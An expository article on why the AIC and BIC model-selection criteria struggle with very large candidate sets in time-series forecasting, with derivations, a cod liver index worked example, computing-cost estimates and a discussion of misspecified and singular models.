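# Why AIC and BIC struggle to select among very large model classes in time series forecasting

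## How AIC and BIC choose a forecasting model

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are scores for comparing statistical models of the same data. Each combines a measure of how poorly a model fits with a penalty for the number of parameters estimated, so lower scores are better. Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in the early 1970s, Gideon Schwarz introduced BIC in 1978, and standard statistical software now computes both. To choose a forecasting model with either criterion, a program fits a list of candidate models to the history of a time series, scores each one, and forecasts with the lowest-scoring model.

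Statisticians call the list a model class, or candidate set. With half a dozen candidates, the method is quick and the theory behind it is solid. But ten optional predictors, each included or left out, already give 1,024 models, and twenty give more than a million. The standard derivations of AIC and BIC don't account for lists this long, and understanding where they fail requires knowing what the two scores estimate.

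### Models, likelihood and parameters

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, such as monthly sales or yearly fish catches. A forecast is a prediction of later values from earlier ones. A parametric model is a formula with a fixed number of unknown constants, called parameters. Once the parameters have values, the formula assigns a probability density to every possible series.

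Ionides's *Analysis of Time Series* defines the likelihood as the model's density at the observed data, taken as a function of the parameters. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the parameter values that make this density as high as possible. Below, L is the maximized likelihood, k is the number of estimated parameters, n is the number of observations, and log is the natural logarithm. The density of a whole time series is the product of the densities of each value given the values before it, so log L is the sum of the logs of these densities, each of which scores a one-step-ahead forecast.

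Most candidate models come from a few families. An autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p), predicts each value from the p values before it. For example, an AR(1) might model monthly demand as 20 plus 0.8 times last month's demand, plus a random error. If last month's demand was 110, the forecast is 108. The model's three parameters are the constant, the coefficient and the variance of the error.

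ARIMA models can also work on the changes in a series instead of its levels (differencing) and use past forecast errors as inputs alongside past values. In ARIMA(p,d,q), p is the number of lagged values, d is the number of times the forecaster differences the series, and q is the number of lagged errors. A simple example is the random walk, ARIMA(0,1,0), in which each value is the previous one plus an error, so the best forecast for tomorrow is today's value. Buchwitz notes in lecture slides that an ARIMA model can rarely be interpreted in terms of visible trend or seasonality, though the family covers a huge range of patterns.

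Exponential smoothing, or ETS (for error, trend, seasonality), estimates the level of a series and updates it with every new observation. With a smoothing weight of 0.84, an old level of 40 and a new observation of 45, the new level is 0.84 × 45 + 0.16 × 40 = 44.2, which is also the next forecast. In *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008) date the methods to the 1950s and the likelihood framework required to compute AIC to much later work, with key papers in 1997 and 2002.

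Counting parameters takes some care. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* reports a seasonal ETS model of quarterly cement production with two smoothing weights, a starting level and four starting seasonal factors. The four factors must average one, so only three are free, and including the error variance brings k to seven. The reported AIC, AICc and BIC are consistent with that count and 80 quarters of data.

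### From Kullback-Leibler divergence to AIC

AIC begins with a measure of how far a model is from the truth. Write f for the density that really generates the data and g for the density that the model assigns. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

D(f, g) = E[log f(y)] − E[log g(y)],

where E averages over data drawn from f. It equals zero when f and g agree and is positive otherwise. Nobody knows f, but E[log f(y)] is the same number for every candidate and drops out of any comparison. What remains is E[log g(y)], the average log density that the model gives to new data. Ranking models by divergence therefore amounts to ranking them by how well they anticipate data they have not met, which is close to what a forecaster wants.

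Log L divided by n, the obvious estimate of that average, is too high because the same data were used to choose the parameters. The 2023 review *Information criteria for model selection*, by Zhang, Yang and Ding, calculates the excess with a second-order expansion, roughly as follows.

Suppose the model contains the truth, at parameter values θ\*, and fitting gives the estimate θ̂. On the fitting data, θ̂ has a higher log-likelihood than θ\* because it is chosen to maximise it. In large samples, the difference is half of a squared, standardised distance between θ̂ and θ\*. That squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, whose mean is k, so the difference averages k/2. On a new series of the same length, θ\* is the best value on average, and the log-likelihood at θ̂ is lower by half the same squared distance, again k/2 on average. The two differences add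 up, so the log-likelihood on the fitting data overstates the expected log-likelihood on new data by about k.

For example, the unknown mean of n independent normal observations with a known variance of 1 can be estimated by the sample average, with an average squared error of 1/n. Using this estimate instead of the true mean raises the log-likelihood of the sample by n/2 times the squared error, which averages 1/2. On n new observations, it lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 1/2. Estimating this one parameter therefore makes the log-likelihood higher on the original sample than on new data by an average of 1.

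Subtracting k from log L removes the bias. Multiplying by −2, which is only a convention, gives

AIC = −2 log L + 2k.

One assumption in the derivation is that the model contains the true distribution. Takeuchi's information criterion, from 1976, relaxes this by replacing k with a quantity estimated from the data, which reduces to k when the model is correct. A less obvious assumption is that the forecaster fixes the model before looking at the data, since the derivation averages over possible samples while holding the model constant. The correction of k is therefore right on average for a single model chosen in advance, but it does not account for the further bias in the score of a model selected because it scored lowest among many.

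The expansion also needs a large sample. For short series, Hurvich and Tsai proposed a corrected version in 1989, which they derived for linear regression with normal errors:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

For a model with 10 parameters, the AICc correction adds 7.6 to AIC's penalty of 20 when there are 40 observations, but less than 0.6 when there are 400. The textbook section *Estimation and order selection* recommends AICc for ARIMA models but warns that none of these criteria is a good guide to d, the number of differences. Differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood, so scores for different values of d are not comparable.

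### BIC and the probability of a model

Unlike AIC, BIC is meant to identify the candidate that is most probable given the data. By Bayes' theorem, a model's probability after seeing the data (its posterior probability) is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over all the model's parameter values, weighted by a prior distribution on them, whereas AIC uses the maximum. Averaging already penalises size, because a model with many parameters spreads its prior over many combinations of values, most of which fit badly.

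The average is an integral that rarely has a closed form, but in a large sample the likelihood has a single sharp peak at θ̂, and the integral is close to the height of the peak times its volume (the Laplace approximation). The height is L. The width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in each direction, so with k parameters the volume shrinks in proportion to n to the power −k/2. Taking logarithms leaves log L − (k/2) log n, plus terms that stop mattering as n grows. Multiplying by −2 again gives

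BIC = −2 log L + k log n.

The derivation of BIC drops the prior probability of the model itself. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) keeps this prior as a separate term, −2 log π, until the last step and then discards it. Discarding it does not change which model is selected if every model on the list has the same prior probability. But equal priors are an assumption about the whole list, and how reasonable that assumption is depends on what the list contains. It looks harmless for six candidates, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the prior needs explicit attention when there are exponentially many.

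In practice, AIC and BIC differ only in the penalty for each parameter, which is 2 for AIC and log n for BIC, where n is the number of observations. BIC's penalty is larger when n is at least 8. For models with normal errors, −2 log L is n times the log of the estimated error variance, plus a constant, so the penalty determines how much an extra parameter must reduce this variance to improve the score. With 100 observations, the reduction must be about 2% to lower AIC and about 4.5% to lower BIC. With 1,000 observations, the thresholds are 0.2% and 0.7%.

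### A worked example: 154 years of cod livers

Norwegian fishery records provide a real example small enough to follow by hand. Hermansen, Hjort and Kjesbu (2016), in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index*, analysed liver weight as a percentage of the total weight of Northeast Arctic cod in the commercial catch, with one value for each year from 1859 to 2012. They fitted autoregressions of order p, from 0 to 5, where order 0 is independent scatter around a constant mean. Each model has a mean, a noise scale and p coefficients, so it has k = p + 2 parameters.

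Their paper uses the opposite sign convention, so higher scores are better. The table reverses the signs and adds two columns, the fit term and AICc, both calculated from the published figures.

| Model | k | −2 log L | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(0) | 2 | 491.5 | 495.5 | 495.6 | 501.6 |
| AR(1) | 3 | 357.7 | 363.7 | 363.9 | 372.9 |
| AR(2) | 4 | 355.5 | 363.5 | 363.8 | 375.6 |
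| AR(3) | 5 | 355.0 | 365.0 | 365.4 | 380.2 |
| AR(4) | 6 | 355.0 | 367.0 | 367.6 | 385.2 |
| AR(5) | 7 | 354.9 | 368.9 | 369.7 | 390.2 |

Using last year's value adds one parameter and lowers the fit term by 133.8, more than any sensible penalty would add. A second lag lowers it by another 2.2. The AIC penalty for that lag is 2, so AR(2) has the lower AIC by 0.2. The BIC penalty is log 154, about 5.0, so AR(1) has the lower BIC by 2.7. From the third lag on, the fit term hardly changes, so each added lag raises both scores by roughly the penalty for one parameter.

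Neither margin is large. If we use BIC to approximate posterior probabilities, AR(1) gets about 78% and AR(2) about 20%. The two models are nearly tied under AIC, as Hermansen and colleagues observe, and under AICc the gap shrinks to about 0.1, which is within the rounding of the published figures.

The selected kind of model forecast better than a simple average. From 1900 to 2012, one-year-ahead predictions from an AR(2) with a linear trend missed by 0.61 percentage points on average, compared with 0.75 for the average of the three preceding years. AIC and BIC were both lower without the trend, so they favored leaving it out. But when the same researchers estimated the error of a ten-year-ahead forecast, using a criterion built for one specific target, a model with a trend did best. AIC and BIC each give a single ranking whatever the forecast horizon, and that ranking may be wrong for a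 forecaster who cares about a distant one.

### Consistency, efficiency and Yang's theorem

The choice between AIC's AR(2) and BIC's AR(1) depends on the aim and on whether any candidate contains the true process. Statisticians judge selection rules by two large-sample properties. A rule is consistent if its probability of selecting the true model, meaning the smallest candidate that contains the process behind the data, tends to one as n grows. A rule is asymptotically efficient if the forecast loss of the model it selects, divided by the loss of the best candidate, tends to one, where loss excludes the random noise that no model could predict. Unlike consistency, efficiency is meaningful even when no candidate contains the true process.

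AIC is not consistent, as a comparison of two models shows. Suppose both contain the truth, but the larger has one superfluous parameter. That parameter still improves −2 log L a little by fitting noise, and in large samples the improvement follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, regardless of n. AIC keeps the parameter when the improvement exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time. BIC is consistent because it requires a larger improvement as n grows. Its chance of keeping the parameter is about 3% at 100 observations and under 1% at 1,000, and approaches zero as n increases further.

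Whether AIC or BIC is more efficient depends on whether the list of candidates includes the true model. When no candidate is true but larger ones approximate the process ever better, AIC is efficient and BIC is not, because BIC's heavier penalty leads to models that are too small. In *Efficient and Consistent Data-Driven Model Selection for Time Series*, Bardet, Kare and Kengne (2021) prove that when a finite list includes the true model, BIC outperforms AIC both in forecast risk and in finding that model. Their result covers a broad family of time series models, including ARMA models (ARIMA without the differencing) and the GARCH models that economists use for changing volatility. The familiar advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation is therefore too simple, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the misleading folklore of the subject.

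These results all describe limits, but real series are finite. *Estimating the ARMA orders* simulates 100 series of length 100 from an AR(2) with coefficients 0.8 and 0.1, and uses an automatic routine to choose the order of each by AICc. The routine chose order 1 for 71 series, order 2 for 22 and order 3 for 7. It usually missed the true order, but this hardly matters for forecasting, because leaving out the second lag raises the one-step error variance by about 1%, and estimating one more coefficient from 100 observations also raises it by about 1%.

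Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that in regression no penalty can fully combine the strengths of both criteria. AIC is minimax-rate optimal, meaning that its worst-case error over all possible true parameter values shrinks with n as fast as any method can achieve. Yang showed that every consistent rule, such as BIC, must fall short of this rate, and that averaging the models with Bayesian weights does not avoid the problem.

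A rule that adds the same penalty for each parameter cannot be both consistent and worst-case optimal, because consistency requires the penalty to grow without limit as n grows, while worst-case optimality requires it to stay bounded. With a growing penalty, the rule leaves out some real coefficients that are large enough to be worth estimating but too small to offset the penalty. *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, a later talk by Yang (2008), quantifies the loss for two nested models. If the probability of wrongly picking the larger model falls in proportion to 1/n, the worst-case error is at least of order (log n)/n, although 1/n is attainable.

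Efficiency is a weaker requirement because it holds the truth fixed while n grows, and a rule can be efficient whether or not the true model is on the list. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) describes an index, computed from the data, for judging whether the true model is effectively on the list, and then uses BIC if it is and AIC if it isn't. The bridge criterion, which Ding and colleagues published in 2018, builds the switch into the penalty, which is n^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) for a model with k parameters. Each further parameter adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the criterion works something like BIC for small models and something like AIC for large ones.

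### Where a long list causes trouble

This theory assumes a modest number of candidate models. According to Zhang and colleagues, AIC and BIC suit nested models with one candidate per size, as in the cod example, or all subsets of a small, fixed number of predictors. Six autoregressions on 154 observations easily fit that description, but a class of many thousands of models does not.

Scoring a very large model class takes a lot of computation. Each score needs a maximised likelihood, and for most ARIMA and ETS models the program must run a numerical search to find it. The lowest score also tends to make its model look better than it will prove, because the correction of k holds for a model fixed in advance, not for one chosen from thousands partly by luck. A forecaster can ease both problems by shortening the list of candidates, but this may remove every model that describes the series adequately.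 Neither AIC nor BIC can show that this has happened, because both only rank the models that remain.

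## Listing the candidates and counting the fits

Forecasters usually pick a model family and a limit on its size, and software generates every candidate within that limit. Raising the limit slightly, or letting each term be included or left out independently, can turn dozens of models into millions.

### How fast a list grows

Seasonal ARIMA models have two orders besides p and q. P is the number of lagged values taken whole seasons apart, such as the same month in each of the last two years, and Q is the number of lagged errors taken the same way. The series may also need D seasonal differences, each of which subtracts the value one season earlier. If a forecaster has settled d and D and caps p + q + P + Q at K, the number of possible models is

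C(K + 4, 4) = (K + 4)(K + 3)(K + 2)(K + 1)/24,

which counts the ways to share K units among the four orders and a fifth pile for unused units. There are 5 models at K = 1, 70 at K = 4 and 495 at K = 8. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, searched lists of this kind for 50,045 monthly series. They also fitted each model with a constant whenever d + D was at most 1, which doubles the list to 990 at K = 8.

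The ETS family, by contrast, is finite. The error can be additive or multiplicative, the trend can take five forms, and the seasonal pattern can take three, so there are 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 models. Eleven of them can be difficult to estimate and can produce infinite forecast variances at long horizons. Petropoulos and colleagues count 19 usable models for seasonal data and 8 for nonseasonal data.

A list of candidate models grows fastest when each term can be included or left out independently, because every extra term doubles the count. A forecaster of hourly electricity demand might consider autoregressions on the last 24 hours. Nested models with orders from 0 to 24 give 25 candidates, but allowing any subset of the 24 lags gives 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

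Vector autoregressions, which forecast several series together from the recent past of all of them, have even more candidate models. With five series and four lags, each equation has 20 lag coefficients and the whole model has 100. Allowing any of them to be zero gives 2^100 models, about 1.3 × 10^30. If the errors of the five equations are uncorrelated, the log-likelihood is a sum of five separate parts, so a program can search the 2^20 subsets for each equation separately, fitting about 5.2 million regressions in all. If the errors are correlated, the log-likelihood doesn't separate this way, and the equations have to be searched jointly.

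Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2025), in *Rethinking Climate Econometrics*, faced the same growth in the number of candidates when they used real data to predict countries' economic growth from 59 climate variables. They took each variable and its square, in the current year and each of the five years before, which gave 59 × 2 × 6 = 708 predictors and about 10^213 possible subsets. These include about 250,000 pairs, 59 million triples and 10 billion sets of four. They judged a full search infeasible beyond two or three predictors, and ran one only for pairs. Classes generated by recursive rules, such as kernel grammars and context trees, can be even larger.

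### From counts to computing time

A rough estimate of the cost of an exhaustive search is

computing time = models × seconds per fit × series × refits.

The table assumes one series, one round of fitting, and a millisecond per fit. That speed is realistic for a small least-squares regression but optimistic for ARIMA or ETS, which need a numerical search.

| Class | Models | Time at 1 ms per fit |
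|---|---|---|
| ETS, all forms | 30 | 0.03 seconds |
| Seasonal ARIMA, K = 8 | 495 | 0.5 seconds |
| Pairs from 708 predictors | 250,000 | 4 minutes |
| Subsets of 24 lags | 16.8 million | 4.7 hours |
| Triples from 708 predictors | 59 million | 16 hours |
| Sets of four from 708 predictors | 10 billion | 4 months |
| Vector autoregressions, 5 series and 4 lags | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

Faster computers help with the middle rows of this table, but the last row would still take 40 trillion years on a machine a million times faster.

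The other two factors can make even a short list slow to fit. ARIMA and ETS are usually local models, which *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines as models with parameters estimated from a single series. A business with many series must therefore repeat the whole search for each one. Petropoulos and colleagues put Walmart's range at about 200,000 products in more than 10,000 stores, or 2 billion combinations. If an ETS fit takes a hundredth of a second, fitting 19 models to each of 2 billion series would take 380 million seconds, or 12 years on one processor core. Repeating this every week would keep more than 600 cores busy all the time.

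Refits also multiply the computation needed to test models on past data. In a rolling-origin test, the program forecasts from one date, moves forward, and may fit the models again with the new observations. Testing over 36 months with monthly refits takes 36 times as many fits as a single round. Even the simplest held-out test requires two fits per model, one for the test and one for the final forecast. AIC and BIC require only one, which is a strong practical argument for using them when the list of models is long.

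A higher limit also tends to increase both the number of models and the seconds per fit, because the models it adds are the largest ones. In the experiments by Petropoulos and colleagues, the list at K = 8 was 99 times as long as at K = 1 but took more than 9,000 times as long to search, mainly because of high seasonal orders.

### When each score is an integral

The time per fit depends on the score as well as the model. AIC and BIC need only the peak of the likelihood. BIC uses it to approximate the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, but a program can instead compute the evidence in full:

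Z = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ,

where L(θ) is the likelihood at parameter values θ and π(θ) is their prior density. Naik and Handley (2025), in *Nested Sampling for ARIMA Model Selection in Astronomical Time-Series Analysis*, did this for grids of ARIMA models.

Nested sampling starts with a set of "live points" drawn from the prior, 100 in these grid searches. The algorithm repeatedly discards the points with the lowest likelihood and replaces them with draws from the prior that have a higher likelihood, so the live points occupy a smaller and smaller region. It uses the share of points discarded to estimate how fast the region shrinks, then adds up likelihood times volume, layer by layer, to get Z.

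Naik and Handley ran their search on a laptop with a simulated series of 1,000 points. It took 71 seconds for a 2 × 2 grid of p and q, 1,046 seconds for a 5 × 5 and 3,473 seconds for a 7 × 7. If these grids hold 4, 25 and 49 models, the average time per model rises from 18 seconds to 71. Fitting a non-seasonal ARIMA model by maximum likelihood typically takes a few seconds at most.

The difference comes from how many times the program must evaluate the likelihood. Naik and Handley, for example, fitted an ARIMA(9,0,1) model to yearly sunspot numbers. In their setup it has 21 unknowns: ten coefficients, nine values from before the series began, a mean and a noise scale. Each new live point takes a chain of 6 × 21 = 126 random steps, with at least one evaluation per step. The program replaces 50 of the 100 points at a time, which roughly halves the region. The information gain they report implies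 that the posterior fills about e^−19 of the prior, so reaching it takes about 27 halvings, 1,350 new points and 170,000 evaluations. A numerical maximizer usually needs hundreds or a few thousand. Large models also need extra computation because most random draws of the coefficients describe an unstable process, and the program must discard them.

The extra computation may sometimes be worth it. With sunspot data from 1700 to 1954, the model evidence favored ARIMA(9,0,1), while BIC favored ARIMA(3,0,3). Over the following 54 years, the root mean squared forecast error was 42 for the first model and 60 for the second, though this is only one series and one test period. The maximum likelihood routine also failed to converge for several of the larger models, which left them without a usable BIC. Failed fits can therefore remove models from the comparison, and the missing models are not a random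 selection.

### Which candidates can share a score

AIC and BIC compare likelihoods, so their scores are comparable only if every model assigns a density to the same observations and the software computes that density by the same convention. Fitting every model on a list does not guarantee that these conditions hold.

Differencing breaks the first condition. Suppose sales in five successive months are 100, 103, 101, 106 and 110. A model with d = 0 describes these five numbers, while a model with d = 1 describes the four changes, 3, −2, 5 and 4. The table gives the AIC of two simple models with normal errors and two parameters each. One treats sales as scatter around a constant mean, and the other, a random walk with drift, treats the changes the same way. The last column repeats the calculation with sales in thousands, so that 100 becomes 0.100.

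| Model and data | AIC, single units | AIC, thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, all five values | 31.1 | −38.0 |
| Random walk with drift, four changes | 23.3 | −32.0 |
| Constant mean, last four values | 25.1 | −30.1 |

In single units, the random walk beats the constant mean fitted to all five values by 7.8. In thousands, it loses by 6.0. The choice of unit can't affect which model forecasts better, so the comparison in the first two rows is meaningless. The ranking changes because the random walk's likelihood covers one fewer observation. An observation adds about 5 to the fit term in single units and subtracts about 8 in thousands, so leaving one out helps the random walk in single units but hurts it in thousands. When both models cover the last four months, the random walk is ahead by about 1.8 in either unit.

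Monthly data with one ordinary and one seasonal difference lose 13 observations, which makes the distortion much larger. AIC can therefore compare ARIMA models only when they share the same values of d and D. Hyndsight's *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, a blog post on common misuses, explains that this is why a widely used automatic ARIMA routine first picks the order of differencing with a unit-root test, which checks whether the series needs differencing. The routine uses AIC only for the remaining orders. If the test gives the wrong answer, no later AIC comparison will correct it. Naik and Handley avoid the problem by treating every model as a description of the original, undifferenced series. On a simulated series with a linear trend, they could compare values of d from 0 to 4 directly, and the evidence favored 1.

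Even autoregressions with the same d can be fitted to different observations. With 100 values, a least-squares fit of an AR(1) uses 99 observations and an AR(12) uses 88, because the earliest values lack a full set of lags. In *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*, Ng and Perron (2005) found in simulations that the order AIC or BIC selects is sensitive to whether the forecaster holds the number of observations fixed. Holding it fixed gave the most precise estimates of the order. Here, that means fitting all the models to the last 88 values.

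ARIMA and ETS models treat the start of a series differently. The likelihood of an ETS model depends on an estimated starting level, trend and seasonal pattern, while that of a differenced ARIMA model depends on the first few observations, so their AICs differ even when the models are equivalent. For example, simple exponential smoothing with weight α gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA(0,1,1) with coefficient α − 1, but software reports different AICs for the two.

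In the cement example from OTexts, the best ARIMA model has an AICc of −107.3 and the best ETS model has −0.6. If these values were comparable, a difference of 107 would overwhelmingly favor the ARIMA model. Yet the two models fit the 80 quarters of training data almost equally well, with root mean squared errors of 0.100 for ARIMA and 0.102 for ETS, and the ETS model forecast later data better, with an error of 0.184 against 0.200. Most of the AICc gap arises because the ETS routine omits the constant terms of the normal likelihood, which come to about −124 for 80 observations. Restoring them would bring the ETS model's AICc to about −124, below the ARIMA model's, but the comparison would still be unfair because the ARIMA likelihood covers only 76 seasonal differences.

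The same model can get different AICs from different software because of the constants each function includes. *AIC calculations* (2023) fits the same regression to 100 simulated points with two functions in R. One reports an AIC of 275.6 and the other −8.2, because only the first includes the constant n + n log 2π, which is 283.8. The constant cancels when one function fits every candidate, but a forecaster who compares AICs from several packages may end up ranking models by differences in these constants.

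*Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model* (Svetunkov, 2026) documents software that implements ETS, ARIMA and regression as versions of one model. In an example from R-bloggers' *The first draft of "Forecasting and Analytics with ADAM"* (2022), a seasonal ARIMA model fitted this way to 132 months of data has 16 estimated parameters. These are two coefficients, the error variance and 13 starting values, which replace the 13 observations that differencing would have removed. All 132 observations stay in the likelihood, so the model's AIC is comparable with that of an ETS model from the same software.

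A whole list of candidates can also fail if the likelihood they share misdescribes the data. Schötz and colleagues rejected AIC and BIC for their climate regressions because they said the criteria require independent, identically distributed data, whereas growth rates are correlated across countries and years. That requirement is too strict in general, since an autoregression has a valid likelihood for dependent data. But the likelihood must include the dependence, and an ordinary regression across 203 countries treats the errors as independent. If the errors are correlated, its log-likelihood overstates the information in the data, so a fixed penalty per predictor is likely to be too small.

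### When the number of parameters is the wrong measure

The penalties in AIC and BIC assume that the number of parameters, k, is a good measure of a model's flexibility. Both derivations rely on the likelihood in a large sample having a single rounded peak that falls away in k separate directions. A singular model has no such peak, because whole ranges of parameter values give the same distribution.

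Neural networks are the best-known example. A small forecasting network might sum several hidden units of the form w × tanh(a × last value + b). If w is zero, a and b can take any value without changing the forecast, so a network with one unit too many has a flat ridge in its likelihood instead of a peak. The fitting program can adjust a and b to noise in the sample, which can improve the fit by more than AIC allows for three extra parameters. BIC, in contrast, penalizes the extra unit too heavily, because a ridge has more volume than a peak and the evidence therefore falls more slowly than the penalty of k log n implies.

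Large ARIMA lists contain singular models too. If each value is φ times the previous value, plus a new error, minus φ times the previous error, the two lagged terms cancel and the series is pure noise whatever φ is. The same cancellation can happen whenever p and q are both larger than necessary, which is common among the highest-order models in a long list.

Sumio Watanabe developed two criteria that do not count parameters. WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, dates from 2010 and uses samples from the posterior distribution of the parameters:

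WAIC = −2 Σ log E[g(y_t | θ)] + 2 Σ Var[log g(y_t | θ)],

where g is the density that the model gives to observation t, and the mean and variance are over the posterior. The second sum takes the place of k. If a parameter has no effect on the density, it adds nothing to the variance and the model pays nothing for it. In an ordinary model with a large sample, the sum is close to k and WAIC is close to AIC. Watanabe showed that WAIC is asymptotically equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each observation in turn serves as the test. This result is for independent observations. In a time series, leaving out one value still leaves its neighbors on both sides, so WAIC is a less direct guide to forecasting.

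WBIC, from 2013, approximates the evidence by averaging −log L over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n, or about 0.14 for 1,000 observations. In an ordinary model, this average is about −log L at the likelihood's peak plus (k/2) log n, which is half of BIC. In a singular model, the second term is smaller. For example, if a model predicts y as a × b × x, only the product of a and b matters. BIC's penalty for the two coefficients is 2 log n, or 13.8 with 1,000 observations, while the penalty in twice WBIC is about half that.

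Both criteria require posterior samples for every candidate. WBIC needs only one sampling run per model, which takes less computation than nested sampling but still far more than a maximization. Both criteria correct the penalty for each model, but they make each fit much slower, so they are least practical for the longest lists.

Forecasters noticed the problem with neural networks before these criteria existed. Qi and Zhang (2001), in *An investigation of model selection criteria for neural network time series forecasting*, tried AIC, BIC and several extensions on the S&P 500 stock index, an exchange rate and an interest rate. None of the criteria reliably predicted forecast accuracy on new data, and Qi and Zhang saw no apparent connection between how well a network fitted the past and how well it forecast. Parameter counting may not be the main reason. Hewamalage and colleagues note that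 stock prices are close to a random walk, for which no method can truly beat repeating the last value. With so little to predict, differences in accuracy between networks are mostly luck, and any selection rule would do poorly.

BIC did better in later simulations. *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022) generated data from a known network with 16 parameters and compared three ways of recovering it. Networks selected by BIC performed much like the true one, especially in larger samples, while those selected by AIC had far more parameters and larger errors on new data. Selecting by held-out error almost never recovered the right architecture, though AIC did even worse. This fits the theory, since AIC's penalty is too small to exclude an unnecessary hidden unit and BIC's is large enough. But the true network was small and was among the candidates,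 which is the most favorable case for BIC.

Practical networks are often much larger. One with 10 lags as inputs and 20 hidden units has 241 weights. With 200 monthly observations, k exceeds n, so the denominator in AICc is negative and the formula can't be used. Programs also commonly stop training early or shrink the weights to prevent overfitting, so they don't reach the maximum likelihood that AIC and BIC require. Machine learning methods usually rely on held-out data instead, and their lists of candidates can also be long. For a benchmark model built from regression trees, Petropoulos and colleagues chose among 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 combinations of settings by mean absolute error on the last observation of each series.

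## When the list is short and every model on it is wrong

If a forecaster shortens the list to AR(0) and AR(1) but the series needs a second lag, both models are misspecified, meaning that neither contains the process that generated the data. AIC or BIC will still select one of them.

### What a wrong model converges to

When a model contains the true process, its maximum likelihood estimates approach the true parameter values as the series gets longer. When a model is misspecified, its estimates instead approach the values that bring it as close as possible to the true process, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Statisticians call these values the pseudo-true, or least false, parameters.

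Suppose each value of a series is 0.7 times the last value, minus 0.6 times the value before that, plus noise with a variance of 1. An AR(1) fitted to a very long stretch of this series has a coefficient of 0.44, which is the correlation between neighboring values. The AR(1)'s one-step forecasts have an error variance of 1.56, compared with 1 for an AR(2), and more data will not narrow the gap.

The pseudo-true coefficient is the best one for forecasting one step ahead, because the likelihood measures one-step error. To forecast two steps ahead, the AR(1) multiplies the latest value by the square of the coefficient, 0.19. But values two steps apart have a correlation of −0.29 in this process, so the forecast tends to have the wrong sign. Its error variance is 2.22, which is worse than the 1.93 from always forecasting the mean. Regressing each value directly on the one two steps earlier also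 uses a single coefficient, and its error variance is 1.77. *Negative Moment Bounds for Sample Autocovariance Matrices of Stationary Processes* (Huang, Ing and Yu, 2023) uses direct regressions of this kind because they are robust when the model is wrong.

A wide AIC margin over the runner-up is no evidence that the winning model is adequate. With 100 observations, AR(1) beats AR(0) by about 20 points on average, but an AR(2), which isn't on the list, would beat the AR(1) by more than 40. AIC doesn't measure how far the winner is from the process, because it leaves out E[log f(y)], the one term needed to do so.

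A model can leave out an influential variable and still be correctly specified. *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series Models* (Hsu, Ing and Tong, 2019) defines a model as correctly specified if its forecast equals the expected value of the outcome given a stated set of information. Suppose sales depend on price and weather, and prices carry no information about the weather. A regression of sales on the current price is then correctly specified for a forecaster who sees only prices. If past prices help predict the weather, the same regression is misspecified because it ignores them.

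### Approximation error and estimation error

Besides noise that no model could predict, a forecast has two sources of error. Approximation error is the extra error that remains when the model uses its pseudo-true parameters. Estimation error comes from estimating those parameters from a limited sample. Only estimation error shrinks as the series grows.

Hsu and colleagues proved a formula that separates the two for least-squares forecasts h steps ahead:

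mean squared forecast error = MI + (L_h + o(1))/n.

MI, the misspecification index, is the error variance at the pseudo-true coefficients, so it includes both the noise and the approximation error. L_h, the variability index, determines the estimation error, and o(1) stands for terms that vanish as n grows. If x_t is the vector of predictors at time t and ε_t is the h-step error at the pseudo-true coefficients, then

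L_h = tr(R⁻¹C_0) + 2[tr(R⁻¹C_1) + … + tr(R⁻¹C_{h−1})],

where R = E(x_t x_t′), C_s = E(x_t x_{t+s}′ ε_t ε_{t+s}), and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one-step forecasts from a single predictor, this reduces to E(x²ε²)/E(x²). If the size of the errors is unrelated to x, that is simply the error variance σ², and estimating the coefficient costs σ²/n. If errors are larger when x is far from its mean, the coefficient costs more. The later terms, C_1 onward, appear only for longer horizons, where successive forecast errors can overlap.

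Surprisingly, one formula covers both correct and misspecified models. In a misspecified model, the error being forecast can be correlated with earlier predictors, which adds a cross-product term to the calculation. Hsu and colleagues found that this term cancels against part of the estimation error, leaving only the terms in L_h. The proof requires stationary data whose dependence fades fast enough over time.

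One of their examples shows how the two errors trade off. A series y follows a predictor w with a delay of one period, and w is itself an AR(2) with a variance of 1:

y_{t+1} = a w_t + ε_{t+1}, w_t = θ₁w_{t−1} + θ₂w_{t−2} + δ_t.

Take a = 1, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 0.3. The correct model for two steps ahead is then

y_{t+2} = 0.5w_t + 0.3w_{t−1} + δ_{t+1} + ε_{t+2}.

Suppose the list contains only a model without w_{t−1}. Neighboring values of w have a correlation of 0.5/(1 − 0.3) = 0.714, so w_t can partly stand in for the missing lag, and the pseudo-true coefficient on w_t rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.714 = 0.714. The model's error variance is 1 − 0.714² = 0.490, compared with 0.446 for the correct model. Dropping the lag therefore adds 0.044 to the error variance at every sample size.

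Keeping the lag means estimating another coefficient, which adds prediction error. The amount depends on the variance of ε, which the example doesn't specify. If that variance is 1 and all the variables are normal, L_2 is 2.89 for the correct model and 1.48 for the smaller one, so estimating the second lag's coefficient adds 1.41/n. The two models predict equally well when 1.41/n = 0.044, at about 32 observations.

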